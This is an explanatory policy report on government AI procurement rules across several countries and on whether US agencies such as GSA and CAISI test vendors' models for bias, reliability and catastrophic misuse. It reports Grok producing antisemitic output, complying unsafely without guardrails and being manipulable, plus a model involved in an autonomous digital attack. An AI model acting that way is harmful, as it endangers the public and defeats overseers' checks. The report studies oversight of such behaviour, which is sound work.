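The Canadian Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments, not vendors, to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before using a system to make, or help make, an administrative decision about someone. Officials answer roughly 100 questions about the decision, the data, the people affected and the steps taken to reduce harm.

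The answers produce an impact score, expressed as a percentage of the maximum. If the department earns at least 80 percent of the available mitigation points, it subtracts 15 percent from the raw impact score. The result falls into one of four levels, each 25 percentage points wide. Higher levels bring stricter duties, and at the top two levels, a person must make the final decision. The department then publishes the results.

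A vendor contributes by answering the department's questions about its product. The directive also protects the government's right to access and test proprietary systems when it needs to for an audit, investigation or court case. This right is stronger than a request for a system card. But the questionnaire measures how a particular decision affects the people it concerns, so a model's knowledge of pathogens would not raise the score of a system that processes visa applications. An AI office assistant that makes no administrative decisions would not need the assessment.

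Canada also keeps a list of prequalified AI suppliers. Companies apply to join one of three bands, for contracts of up to 1 million, 4 million or 9 million Canadian dollars, and must show that they can deliver AI competently and ethically. Canada could use the list as the kind of gate that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed for US contracts. To admit a company, Canada currently assesses its general ability, mostly from documents, and does not require an evaluation of any model.

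JSP 936, the UK defense ministry's November 2024 directive on dependable AI, is binding inside the ministry. The ministry's main organizations must appoint senior officers for responsible AI, and project teams must assess ethical risks and gather evidence that a system is safe, secure and reliable enough for its role. The directive affects suppliers through their contracts and the evidence that project teams demand. It covers AI that British forces will use, so a supplier might have to show that its software identifies vehicles reliably in fog, but the directive does not require it to test whether the public could use its model to design a weapon.

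Japan's Digital Agency issued a guideline on buying and using generative AI in May 2025. It applies to ministries, each of which appoints a chief AI officer. Staff judge a project's risk from factors such as who will use the system, what work it will do and whether a person will review its output. The guideline comes with checklists for procurement and for contracts. Officials turn the relevant items into requirements, and bidders explain how they meet them.

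The checklists draw on the work of Japan's AI Safety Institute, whose evaluation guide includes the control of harmful output, such as information about terrorism and crime. A ministry therefore has a clear basis for asking whether a chatbot refuses questions about explosives or malware. The vendor could answer by describing its filters and showing some refusals. This would tell the ministry how its own chatbot behaves, but not how much the model could help an attacker. The weapons category in the rescinded US memorandum M-24-18 has the same gap.

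### South Korea's preference for assessed products

South Korea's AI Framework Act, or AI Basic Act, took effect on January 22, 2026. Under Article 35, a company that offers high-impact AI should try to assess in advance how the product could affect people's fundamental rights. When public bodies intend to use high-impact AI, they must give priority to products that have been assessed, according to Sun Gyoo Kang's guide to the Act for businesses. Article 30 contains a similar preference for high-impact AI that has been verified or certified as safe and trustworthy.

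A Korean supplier therefore has a reason to do the assessment before any agency shows interest. It may win the sale over a competitor that has not done one, and it can reuse the assessment in later bids.

Article 35 places a firmer duty on the buyer than on the seller. It only requires companies to make an effort to carry out the assessment, and the government cannot fine a company that skips it or order the company to correct the failure. The public body must give assessed products priority consideration, but the article does not set a number of points or a price advantage, so a city could consider the assessed product first and still buy a cheaper one that was not assessed.

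#### Which products qualify

A product counts as high-impact only if it could significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights and is used in a listed field. The *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, in a translation from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, lists fields that include energy, drinking water, health care, medical devices, nuclear facilities, criminal investigations that use biometric data, hiring and lending, transport, public services and student assessment. The government can add others by decree.

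Weapons development and cyberattacks are not on the list, so a general-purpose model does not become high-impact merely because it could help an attacker. The entry on nuclear materials covers their safe management, so it would apply to software that helps run a reactor but not to a chatbot that explains how to build a bomb. Kang adds that the Act exempts AI made or used solely for national defense or security.

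South Korea's science ministry has narrowed the category further. Its guideline on public services covers certain fully automated decisions about eligibility, ranking and costs. If an official reviews each case before deciding, the system will usually fall outside the category. The ministry noted that few current uses other than highly automated cars would qualify. The preference therefore applies to a small share of what public bodies buy for now.

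Under Article 35, a Korean city buying software that decides applications for housing aid without staff review must give priority to a product whose effects on applicants have been assessed. If the city is buying a chatbot to draft letters that staff will check, Article 35 probably gives no bidder an advantage, even one that has carefully tested whether its model could help someone make biological weapons.

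#### What the assessment covers

The ministry released guidelines for assessing effects on fundamental rights on the day the Act took effect, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. Since an amendment in January 2026, the assessment must also consider groups that have trouble using AI. A draft decree on the amendment added job seekers, farmers and women returning from career breaks to these groups, which already included disabled people, older people and people on low incomes (Asia Business Daily's *Amendment to AI Framework Act Enforcement Decree Prepared*). The supplier of the housing software might check whether farmers with irregular incomes are wrongly refused aid.

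The impact assessment looks beyond the customer to the people whose lives the system affects, such as the applicants, patients or passengers on whom someone uses the product. Most of the Act's other duties on high-impact AI protect its "users", and the ministry counts the company or agency that deploys a system as a user. The assessment does not extend to the possible victims of a stranger who misuses the underlying model.

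The supplier does the assessment itself. Under the ministry's interpretation, the supplier can be a company that resells a system it didn't develop, so it may depend on the developer for much of its evidence. The ministry plans to revise the guidelines once the EU publishes its template for assessing fundamental rights. If Korea and the EU align their forms, a vendor could prepare one assessment for both markets, which would make the Korean preference easier to satisfy.

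ITIF, an American think tank that favors lighter technology regulation, criticizes the Act's assessments and reports as "box-ticking" in *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025). It argues that officials should measure how systems perform after deployment and that South Korea's AI Safety Institute should do the testing. The criticism applies to the purchasing preference because a supplier can earn priority by completing an assessment even if a competitor's product treats people better.

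Testing after deployment is a sensible way to catch a housing tool that refuses the wrong people, since the city can correct those decisions. It is a poor substitute for testing before deployment whether a model can help make a pathogen, because somebody may already have used that help by the time officials notice the problem.

#### The safety duty that purchasing leaves out

South Korean law imposes a duty on companies that could produce evidence about catastrophic misuse. Article 32 requires companies with very large AI systems to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, monitor safety incidents and submit the results to the science minister. These obligations apply to systems that took more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (a measure of computing work) to train, use state-of-the-art technology and could have broad effects on people. In early 2026 no Korean model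 had reached the computing threshold, and only a few American ones had. The US International Trade Administration advises exporters to treat the Article 32 obligations separately from those on high-impact AI.

The purchasing preference in Article 35 does not refer to these results. A developer could submit an excellent analysis of biological and cyber risks to the minister and gain no priority from it when selling to a city. Lawmakers could fix this by extending the preference to products built on models whose developers have met Article 32. The city would then only need to see the ministry's confirmation.

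Such a change might matter more than the Act's penalties. The maximum administrative fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the ministry has suspended most investigations and fines for the first year. That fine would be negligible for a large developer, but losing priority across the public sector could cost it considerably more, depending on how much Korean public bodies spend on its model.

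### A second Korean preference rewards any use of AI

The January 2026 amendment also added a much broader preference in Article 16, which directs public bodies to give priority to AI products and services when buying for their work. This preference took effect on July 21, according to Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026).

Under the draft decree, a product would qualify for this preference if it uses AI. A statutory industry association would confirm that it does, and the ministry could name further products by public notice. The law firm Shin & Kim expects the association's confirmation to become a key requirement in public procurement and urges suppliers to obtain it promptly (*AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고*, 2026). The check does not cover safety, so a product could pass it with severe bias, weak security and no filters against weapons advice.

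The amendment also protects officials from liability if an AI purchase causes losses, unless they acted intentionally or with gross negligence, Asia Business Daily reports. Without some protection, a cautious official might never buy an unfamiliar product. But the protection also gives officials less personal reason to scrutinize what they buy.

If the housing software has had an impact assessment, the city should favor it under both articles. When an AI product without an assessment competes with conventional software, Article 16 favors the AI product, and Article 35 offsets that preference only if another bidder has an assessed AI product. Because few products count as high-impact, most vendors will have more to gain from proving that their products use AI than from assessing its effects.

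Korean agencies have a separate incentive to adopt AI. The ZDNet Korea article *국가AI전략위 "정부 AI 도입, 기술보다 제도가 발목…공공 AX 규칙 다시 짠다"* (한, 2026) reports that the government's annual innovation ratings now include AI measures. The presidential AI strategy committee controls eight points in the ratings, and the first round is due in November and December 2026.

The committee is also working on how agencies pay for AI. Large government computer projects can take two or three years from the first budget request to construction, and the rules assume fixed requirements and a fixed price. Those rules fit poorly with a model that an agency rents by the month or pays for by usage. In October, according to 한, the committee was considering a separate type of contract for AI services and hoped to propose it that month. The stated purpose was to make these services easier to buy. A new standard contract would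 also be a convenient place to require fresh test results or notice of model changes.

Officials are also planning a shared gateway that would receive requests from different ministries, choose a suitable model for each request and keep a record of use. The government could then replace a model without rebuilding connected systems, which would make a threat to drop a vendor more believable. A single entry requirement at the gateway could also cover every ministry. The reported plans cover model choice, access rights and records of use, but do not include such a requirement.

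### California's forms and its proposed certifications

California has had purchasing rules for generative AI since 2024, following an executive order Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2023. State agencies must find out whether a product includes generative AI, even when they did not set out to buy any. Bidders disclose any generative AI and complete a fact sheet, and the agency's chief information officer assesses the risk of the planned use. The state's technology department becomes involved in riskier purchases. The rules bind state agencies directly and vendors through the bidding documents.

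The forms mainly require evidence about the product and its proposed use, such as its data, accuracy, possible bias and human supervision. An agency could learn from this evidence that a chatbot sometimes invents benefit rules and decide not to let the public use it. But the forms do not require a vendor to test whether the chatbot could help someone attack a power grid. California addresses such dangers mainly outside purchasing, through a 2025 law that requires large frontier developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, whether or not they sell to the state.

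Newsom signed a further order, N-5-26, on March 30, 2026. The order gave two state departments 120 days, until July 28, to recommend certifications for AI vendors. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order* (2026) presented it as a way to make companies protect people's rights. Ropes & Gray's *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework* (2026) calls it "legally modest". According to the law firm, vendors would have to attest to and explain their policies, but the departments were only to recommend certifications that the state "may" add to its contracting.

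A summary on longform.social, *California to bar AI vendors that can’t prove bias safeguards* (2026), lists safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and civil rights violations. Its examples of illegal content are child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent. These are misuses by customers or the public, so the proposed certification covers more than errors in the state's own chatbot. The summary doesn't mention weapons or cyberattacks. A vendor could voluntarily include them by explaining its whole acceptable use policy, but its attestation would be a promise about safeguards, not a measurement of what the model can do.

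The order would also take time to affect the AI that California already uses. Akin's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026) notes that the order covers vendors anywhere in the country that want state business but does not tell agencies to revisit existing contracts. Kim and Kesari, in their work for the Federation of American Scientists, found that some state AI contracts run for a decade or more. A long contract signed just before the certifications took effect could therefore not be subject to them until renewal, unless the agency negotiated an earlier change.

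The order also covers which vendors the state may buy from. State agencies are to review federal procurement designations, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *California Issues Executive Order on Procurement* (2026). *California AI Order’s Procurement Play Is a Regulation Shake-up*, a commentary in Bloomberg Government, says the state's information security chief can bypass those designations. California could then keep buying from a company such as Anthropic after the Pentagon had labeled it a supply-chain risk. This could preserve a market for a vendor that refuses certain military uses, but it would not give the vendor a new reason to evaluate its model.

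### The local governments' shared fact sheet

Cities and counties are usually small customers, so many of them use common forms. The GovAI Coalition, which the city of San José started in 2023, has members in hundreds of public agencies and offers an AI FactSheet for vendors to complete. Vendors state what the system is for, what data went into it, how well it performs, where it performs badly and how they check for bias. A city can require a completed FactSheet before buying, but the coalition cannot compel vendors or member agencies to use it.

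A shared form saves work for vendors and governments. A vendor of pothole-detection software can write one description and adapt it for several cities, and each city can compare it with a competitor's. The performance questions help with this comparison, but they are much less useful for a general-purpose model with thousands of possible uses, particularly if a reseller completes the sheet. The FactSheet also has no dedicated question about weapons or cyberattacks. Adding one would be simple, and a developer that had already published an evaluation could answer with a link to its system card. A small vendor would probably copy the developer's answer.

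### Bans on particular foreign models

Several governments have kept products from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, off official devices. Australia ordered its federal agencies to remove them in February 2025, and Texas, New York and Virginia imposed restrictions on state devices around the same time. Officials mainly cited data security and the risk of foreign government access. Congress has also barred DeepSeek from the US Defense Department's systems.

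These purchasing bans exclude a supplier without requiring an assessment from it. DeepSeek could run a thorough biological evaluation and still be barred, and permitted companies remain eligible without running one. A ban may protect an agency's files, but the public can still download the open weights of a DeepSeek model and run it themselves.

### The rules by class of harm

In the table, "yes" means that a rule asks for evidence or safeguards on the subject when it applies.

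| Rule | Whom it binds | Reliability | Bias | Security | Catastrophic misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK disclosure questions | Nobody unless a buyer uses them | No test required | No test required | Limited to handling of information | No |
| UK defense directive, JSP 936 | Defense ministry staff; suppliers by contract | Yes | Yes | Yes | No dangerous-capability evaluation |
| EU model clauses, full version | Buyers and suppliers that sign them | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only foreseeable misuse of the purchased system |
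| Canada's impact assessment | Federal departments | Yes | Yes | In part | No |
| Canada's supplier list | Companies that want to be on it | General competence | General ethics | No model test | No |
| Australia's model clauses | Buyers and sellers that sign them | Yes | Yes | Yes | No dangerous-capability evaluation |
| Japan's guideline | Ministries; vendors by contract | Yes | Yes | Yes | Control of harmful output, but no measure of help to an attacker |
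| South Korea, Article 35 | Public bodies buying high-impact AI | Where errors affect rights | Yes | Where failures affect rights | No |
| South Korea, Article 16 | Public bodies | No | No | No | No |
| California's existing rules | State agencies; vendors through bids | Yes | Yes | Yes | No dangerous-capability evaluation |
| California's proposed certifications | Vendors, if the state adopts them | Not listed | Yes | Not listed | Illegal content listed, but not weapons or cyberattacks |
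| GovAI Coalition FactSheet | Vendors, if an agency requires it | Yes | Yes | In part | No |
| Bans on DeepSeek | Agencies covered by each ban | No | No | By exclusion only | No |

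## Whether agencies check what vendors tell them

A vendor's claims about its model are more useful to a buyer who can test them. Among US civilian agencies, GSA does the most visible testing. It evaluates models before adding them to USAi, its platform where federal employees can try models from several companies, and it has kept at least one off the platform over safety concerns. But the tests officials have described mostly cover offensive output, accuracy and resistance to manipulation. Other parts of the government also kept buying the model that GSA had excluded.

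### How GSA tests models for USAi

USAi grew out of a chatbot that GSA gave its own staff in March 2025. That August, GSA offered the platform to civilian agencies and the Defense Department, with models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. FedScoop's *GSA to unveil USAi, a new tool for federal agencies* reports that before listing a model, GSA tests its safety (for example, whether it produces hate speech), measures how well it answers questions, and red-teams it. Agency administrators can see GSA's results and compare models on cost, speed, usability and sensitivity to bias.

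Zach Whitman, then GSA's chief AI officer and data officer, explained the procedure in FedScoop's *Government coders are studying whether major AI models, including Grok, output hate*. GSA approves models in "families", such as Grok 3 and Grok 4 from Elon Musk's company xAI. A safety team runs the evaluation sets, and a safety board decides whether the family meets its standards. Whitman wanted to test Grok without a system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a user's question), with an ordinary one, and with a "negative" one.

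Testing without a system prompt is a good idea because the prompt can make a model look safer than its training left it, and an agency that builds its own tool on the model may write a different one. Whitman also said that GSA hoped to learn how well models match what companies advertise to agencies, which OMB's documentation rules don't require anyone to check.

Approving whole model families saves work, but two versions in a family can differ greatly in their knowledge of biology or hacking. GSA officials told GAO that they run performance tests on leading models over time because new versions often cost much more and GSA wants to know whether they are worth the higher price.

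Outsiders know little about the content of the tests or the scores a model needs. A GSA-affiliated programmer posted a red-teaming tool called ViolentUTF on a public code site, with a guide that mentions toxicity and misinformation. GSA did not tell FedScoop whether it used other tools. None of the tests that officials described to FedScoop or GAO measures whether a model could help someone make a pathogen or attack a power grid.

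The evaluators may lack the expertise to check some of what vendors tell them. GSA's *Artificial intelligence compliance plan*, written under an OMB memorandum that has since lapsed, lists offices such as technology, purchasing, human resources, finance and legal affairs as the sources of the agency's AI Safety Team. Whitman described a newer team in 2025, which may have different members. People from those offices can judge a chatbot for office workers but would need outside help to judge a biology evaluation.

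Other agencies are likely to rely more on GSA's results over time. USAi was free until September 2026, when GSA introduced a platform fee on top of usage costs (Will, 2026, *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*). The next month Ryan Palmer, who leads AI architecture at GSA, told agencies that in return for the fee, GSA handles the purchasing and testing so that their teams "can just rapidly turn the key" (Bracken, 2026, *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?*).

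That offer is attractive to an agency without data scientists. But if GSA leaves a subject out of its tests, most of its customer agencies will probably never examine that subject either. GSA also now collects fees from agencies that use the models it approves, which gives it some reason to approve popular ones.

### The Grok case

GSA and xAI representatives met on June 4, 2025, and a deal seemed close. In July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X and called itself "MechaHitler". Someone had apparently added an instruction to Grok's system prompt not to "shy away" from certain claims. xAI apologized and blamed a code update. In August, Wired reported that GSA's planned agreement with xAI, similar to those it had made with OpenAI and Anthropic, had fallen through after the posts. GSA told FedScoop that a model's absence from its listings was not a final decision (*Grok for Government appears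 stalled for now*).

GSA's safety team then tested Grok 3 and Grok 4 with help from data scientists. They tried to reproduce the behavior and looked for systemic bias and a root cause. The chief data officer's office reviewed the results and decided that agencies could use Grok 4 within the safety team's guidelines, according to FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation*. On September 25, GSA announced that agencies could buy Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast for 42 cents each until March 2027.

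An unnamed official described the testing to FedScoop, but outsiders could not judge it from the announcement. In October 2025, Tech Policy Press's *The US Government's Use of Elon Musk's Grok AI* called on OMB to release any safety tests behind the Grok deal and to say whether anyone had evaluated the model against the administration's principles of truth-seeking and neutrality.

Grok was still missing from USAi, the government's own test platform, so an agency could buy the model for less than a dollar even though its staff could not try it there.

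In January 2026, users generated large numbers of sexualized images of women and children with Grok, and several governments opened investigations. In *The Case for Suspending Grok's Federal Deployment*, J.B. Branch of the advocacy group Public Citizen argued that federal guidance required agencies to suspend Grok until they had completed a full safety review. That argument is strongest for high-impact uses, where OMB tells agencies to stop using AI that does not meet its minimum risk practices, and weaker for an assistant that summarizes documents.

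Safety staff inside the government also had doubts about Grok. The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (February 27, 2026) reported that a GSA team had sent top officials a report on the model's problems. The report found that the failures "reflect a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations" and were not confined to unusual cases. Public Citizen's *Federal Officials Are Right to Warn About Grok Safety*, a statement on the Journal's article, said that GSA officials had also warned that the model could be manipulated. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that safety concerns were the main reason Grok was not on USAi. In the preceding weeks, GSA staff had been told to add xAI's logo to the platform. They did, but the site still did not offer Grok.

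GSA's two findings are compatible. A model can behave acceptably under careful instructions, as GSA apparently concluded in September, and still comply with dangerous requests without them. The second finding matters more for catastrophic misuse, because an attacker will look for the least guarded version available. It is also the closest GSA's known testing has come to examining such misuse, although the published parts of the report do not mention weapons.

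Josh Gruenbaum, who heads GSA's purchasing service, replied that the agency had reviewed xAI's models rigorously and maintained its "determination to keep it on schedule". He probably meant the Schedule contracts, in which case GSA had read its own team's warning and decided to keep selling the model.

The Pentagon had received several warnings about Grok before it reportedly agreed, in February 2026, to let the model into classified systems. In a classified review in November 2024, the National Security Agency found security concerns with Grok that it did not find with other models, including Claude. During the Biden administration, the Pentagon's AI office declined to use Grok, partly because xAI had not done enough red teaming. More recently, the team of Matthew Johnson, the department's chief of responsible AI, sent memos about Grok's safety up the chain of command. Johnson resigned in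 February 2026, in part because he thought safety had become an afterthought, people familiar with the matter told the Journal.

Much of this comes from anonymous officials, who may have lost an argument inside their agencies. The Journal also reported that officials found Grok good at imitating an adversary in war games. A department could reasonably accept a model's weaknesses for a job like that if it had tested the model and put suitable limits on it.

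In a March 15 letter to Defense Secretary Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) asked whether the department had put Grok through its usual test and evaluation process, and whether it had required fixes for the problems that GSA and the NSA had found. She also asked for a copy of the agreement. The department's May agreements for classified networks included xAI, through SpaceX.

On September 29, the government launched America.gov, a chatbot that answers the public's questions by drawing on almost 29,000 federal websites. Joe Gebbia, the administration's chief design officer, told CNBC that it uses Google's Gemini and Grok (Blanco, 2026, *America.gov*). The chatbot contradicted President Trump on its first day and then began avoiding political questions (Stan, 2026, *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics*). Grok is fairly guarded in a chatbot that answers from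 official pages, so using it there doesn't conflict with GSA's report.

GSA's concerns kept Grok off USAi for at least six months, and the NSA's review discouraged some Pentagon offices from using the model. Neither kept xAI out of the Schedule contracts or the classified networks. Agencies checked this vendor, some of them thoroughly, but no rule required the officials making the larger purchases to act on the results.

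### CAISI's agreement with GSA

On March 18, 2026, three weeks after the Journal's article, GSA signed its memorandum of understanding with CAISI, which has much more experience testing advanced models. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, said the two would develop ways to evaluate "performance, security, and functionality within real-world user workflows". They also planned guidelines for assessing a system before an agency deploys it and tools for measuring its performance afterwards.

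GSA announced that CAISI would help it choose and interpret benchmarks and run hands-on tests, and that the two would write checklists other agencies could use. A good checklist would help a purchasing office that doesn't know which of a vendor's test scores are meaningful.

Performance and functionality are about whether the product does its job, and security in a federal employee's workflow most naturally means protecting the system and its data. Neither announcement mentions biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, or cyberattacks by outsiders.

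CAISI does test models for such dangers, under separate agreements with developers. The announcements do not say that GSA will see those results or that a bad one would keep a model off USAi. Joining the two programs would take little new science, since the testers already work for the same government, but someone would have to decide what result should make a vendor lose its listing.

### What GAO found about testing

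The broadest official study of how agencies buy AI is GAO's April 2026 report, GAO-26-107859. GAO worked on it for 18 months and examined 44 contracts and other agreements for 13 AI purchases, all signed between September 2018 and February 2025. Four of the purchases were at the Defense Department, four at Homeland Security, three at Veterans Affairs and two at GSA. GAO also interviewed Commerce Department officials, mainly about government-wide work.

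GAO picked the cases for variety, so nobody can use them to estimate how often federal agencies test AI. Only four of the 13 purchases involved generative AI, and one of those was USAi. GAO asked how agencies buy AI and whether they share what they learn, but it did not check vendors' claims against the models.

Some contracts had no suitable testing terms because of how the purchase began, as with FEMA's tool for disaster plans. In another case, GSA bought software for tracking building maintenance, and the vendor offered a chatbot as an add-on GSA had not requested. A buyer is unlikely to write test requirements for a feature it never planned to buy. Language models may usually enter agencies this way in the future, as software companies add them to products the government already has.

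When an agency did find a fault, it often kept no record for the next buyer. FEMA used an AI tool to identify damaged buildings in aerial images. Staff noticed that the model was poor at telling types of dwellings apart, and they expected more errors in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the vendor but did not document the problem, and FEMA extended its use of the vendor for another 12 months, though it has since retired the tool. Veterans Affairs dropped a system for spotting signs of suicide risk in survey responses because the improvement was too small to justify the cost. Officials did not record what they had learned, even though the department had several other AI purchases for suicide prevention.

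OMB had told agencies to share such knowledge through an online repository that GSA would develop. As of September 2025, none of the four agencies' policies required officials to collect it. GAO recommended that all four agencies require this, and they agreed. Homeland Security planned to update its guidance by July 2026.

The missing records affect vendors' incentives. If one agency's test results don't reach others, a company that does badly can make the same claims to the next agency. With a shared record, a bad result would hurt a vendor more and a good one would help it more, without any new testing.

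GAO grouped the problems that officials raised into six areas: experts, data and intellectual property, slow purchasing procedures, requirements, testing, and price. Misuse of a model by outsiders was not among them. This suggests that the subject rarely comes up when officials buy AI, though it is weak evidence of what they would say if asked directly.

### Can the government's tests replace the vendor's?

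Hickok complained that vendors evaluate themselves under OMB's rules. The government can run its own tests instead, and GSA's October clause reserves its right to do so. USAi shows that an agency can act on such a right. GSA did not need xAI's help to start testing Grok 3, because the model was available through Microsoft's cloud.

Testing the normal product works well for checking claims about ordinary behavior. A tester can count wrong answers, look for slanted ones and try to talk the model out of a refusal. This works less well for a claim that a model gives little help with biological weapons. Checking that claim requires questions whose answers specialists have verified, and sometimes trials with human volunteers. Evaluators often also need a version of the model without its usual refusals, to see what it could do if someone bypassed them. Only the developer can supply that version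 of a closed model.

Official tests can also be biased. Corynne McSherry, the Electronic Frontier Foundation's legal director, told Will that the clause's phrase "unsolicited ideological content" could mean very different things to different people, and that contractors and the public should be able to understand such requirements. A vendor might reasonably trust its own evaluation more than one whose criteria depend on who is in office.

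The October clause also leaves some of the checking to the main contractor, which must use "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors. The June draft had asked for "due diligence", as Will reported. Neither standard helps much if the developer won't share its evidence.

An agency that can't repeat a biological evaluation could still ask useful questions about it, and a contracting officer doesn't need to know biology to notice that a vendor has avoided answering. The agency could ask whether the developer tested the version now on sale or an earlier one, whether outside experts took part and could publish their disagreements, and what the developer changed because of the results.

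### FedRAMP and the assessors that vendors pay

FedRAMP deals with the shortage of government experts by making the vendor pay for the assessment. A cloud company hires an accredited assessor to examine the security of its service and write a report. Government officials review the report before authorizing the service, and other agencies can then reuse the work.

The assessor earns its income from the companies it judges, so it has a reason to be lenient. But it also needs to keep its accreditation, and it knows that officials will read its report. The report is stronger evidence than a vendor's word, though weaker than an inspection by someone the vendor can't hire or replace.

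GSA has recently worked to speed up authorization for AI. At the end of 2025, it was prioritizing conversational AI for routine federal work and dropping the rule that an AI cloud service needed an agency sponsor to enter the queue (GSA, 2025). It expected to complete the first three authorizations at the lowest level in January 2026. In November, Perplexity became the first company certified under the full version of the faster process, called 20x, in the class closest to the old "moderate" level (Will, 2026, *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*).

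FedRAMP examines the cloud service that runs a model, and a secure service can still run a dangerous model. In August 2026, OpenAI made its GPT-5.6 models available for government work through ChatGPT Enterprise, which FedRAMP had authorized. Kelley (2026) reports in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* that one of the models had been involved in an autonomous digital attack weeks earlier. The authorization could still be sound, because it concerns how well the service protects agency data, but an official would be wrong to treat it as a general judgment of safety.

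A similar program could cover dangerous capabilities. Developers would pay accredited laboratories to evaluate their models, and CAISI could review the reports. The main difficulty is that AI does not yet have a set of tests comparable to the long, detailed catalog of security controls that cloud assessors use. A vague standard gives an assessor more room to favor a paying client. The government would need to settle on at least a minimum set of tests before it could safely leave the testing to firms that developers hire.

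### The rise and fall of software attestation

The federal government has already relied on vendors' signed statements to manage another risk, insecure software. After attackers slipped malicious code into widely used network software from SolarWinds, OMB told agencies in September 2022, in memorandum M-22-18, to use software only from producers that attested to following secure development practices. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a common form for these attestations in March 2024. A company executive had to sign it, and a deliberately false statement could be a crime.

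The form asked for no proof. A company could submit a report from a FedRAMP-accredited assessor instead of signing, but signing was cheaper. A company that could not attest to a practice could explain what it was doing in the meantime and give the agency a plan to fix the gap. A company that lied risked prosecution only if someone discovered the lie.

President Biden tried to add the missing check in January 2025 with an executive order that set out a plan for vendors to send CISA evidence supporting their forms, and for CISA to validate a sample of the forms. President Trump removed those provisions in June 2025, before the program was running. On January 23, 2026, OMB rescinded M-22-18, saying the process was burdensome and put compliance ahead of real security.

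Agencies may still use the form, but they must now write their own policies for judging the security of software and hardware, based on the risks they face. A capable agency can therefore ask for better evidence than a signature, while a busy one can ask for very little. Agencies are in much the same position with dangerous-capability evaluations, except that there they have no standard form to start from.

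## Where models are tested for catastrophic misuse and whether sales depend on it

The US government has people who can judge whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power company's network. They work at CAISI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Energy Department's laboratories rather than in purchasing offices. Developers let them test models under voluntary agreements, and the leading developers also run their own tests. No published US rule makes the government's tests or the developers' own tests a condition of selling to a federal agency.

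### CAISI's agreements with developers

In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI made the first agreements with CAISI's predecessor, the AI Safety Institute, to give it their major new models before and after public release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on May 5, 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the two older partnerships were continuing under updated terms.

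Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with reduced or removed safeguards to evaluate. Specialists from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow work in classified settings, which matters for nuclear questions because the right answers may be secret. An agency that tests a vendor's ordinary chatbot gets none of this access. Developers can use CAISI's findings to improve their products, but NIST describes such improvements as voluntary.

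CAISI brings in the outside specialists through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* announced the group in November 2024. Its initial members came from the Defense Department, the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. The taskforce's subjects include nuclear, chemical and biological security, cyberattacks, and critical infrastructure. By May 2026, it had participants from more than 10 agencies.

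Some of the taskforce's members are also large buyers. The Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office has belonged to it from the start, and also made the department's 2025 agreements with the leading AI companies. A worrying test result could therefore reach the people who choose vendors. But NIST describes the taskforce's work as joint research, risk assessments and red teaming, and mentions no step at which a bad result would stop a purchase.

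The order of events also suggests that sales don't depend on the agreements. Google and xAI won their 2025 defense deals months before they signed with CAISI, and GSA was selling Grok to agencies by September 2025. Anthropic lost its defense sale, and the Pentagon labeled it a supply-chain risk in March 2026, but Anthropic's testing partnership with CAISI was still running that May.

CAISI has had a difficult year since then. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to the commerce secretary about its troubles in August. Khanna (2026) said that Collin Burns, a respected AI researcher, lost the job of leading CAISI four days after starting, and that the next director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. The Commerce Department also took down its web page about the May agreements, though The Next Web's *The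 US Commerce Department deletes website details* notes that this does not necessarily mean it canceled them.

Officials also told CAISI to pause its public reports while the administration carried out Executive Order 14409, the June order on testing frontier models, according to unnamed sources cited by The Wall Street Journal and relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The concern was bipartisan, and Republican Senator Budd's office (2026) published a letter to two White House officials about the same reports. CAISI did release at least one more finding, a July assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 with its British counterpart. By November its staff were reporting to the White House and it had stopped publishing research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

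The lack of published results matters to buyers because the now-rescinded purchasing memorandum M-24-18 let agencies rely on the institute's test documentation. To do the same today, an agency would need CAISI to share its results privately, perhaps through CAISI's agreement with GSA.

CAISI has helped produce one tool that an agency might use directly. In October, Scale AI published DualChem, a test meant to help government agencies judge a model's risk in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). A shared test would save a purchasing office from inventing its own, but somebody would still have to tell the office to run it, and the office would have to decide what score is too dangerous.

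### The 2024 memorandum and its replacement

President Biden gave this testing a formal basis in October 2024 with NSM-25, his national security memorandum on AI. He directed the AI Safety Institute to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before release, the NSA to develop the ability to test models for cyber risks in classified settings, and the Energy Department to do the same for nuclear and radiological risks. NIST presented the taskforce as a way of carrying out the memorandum.

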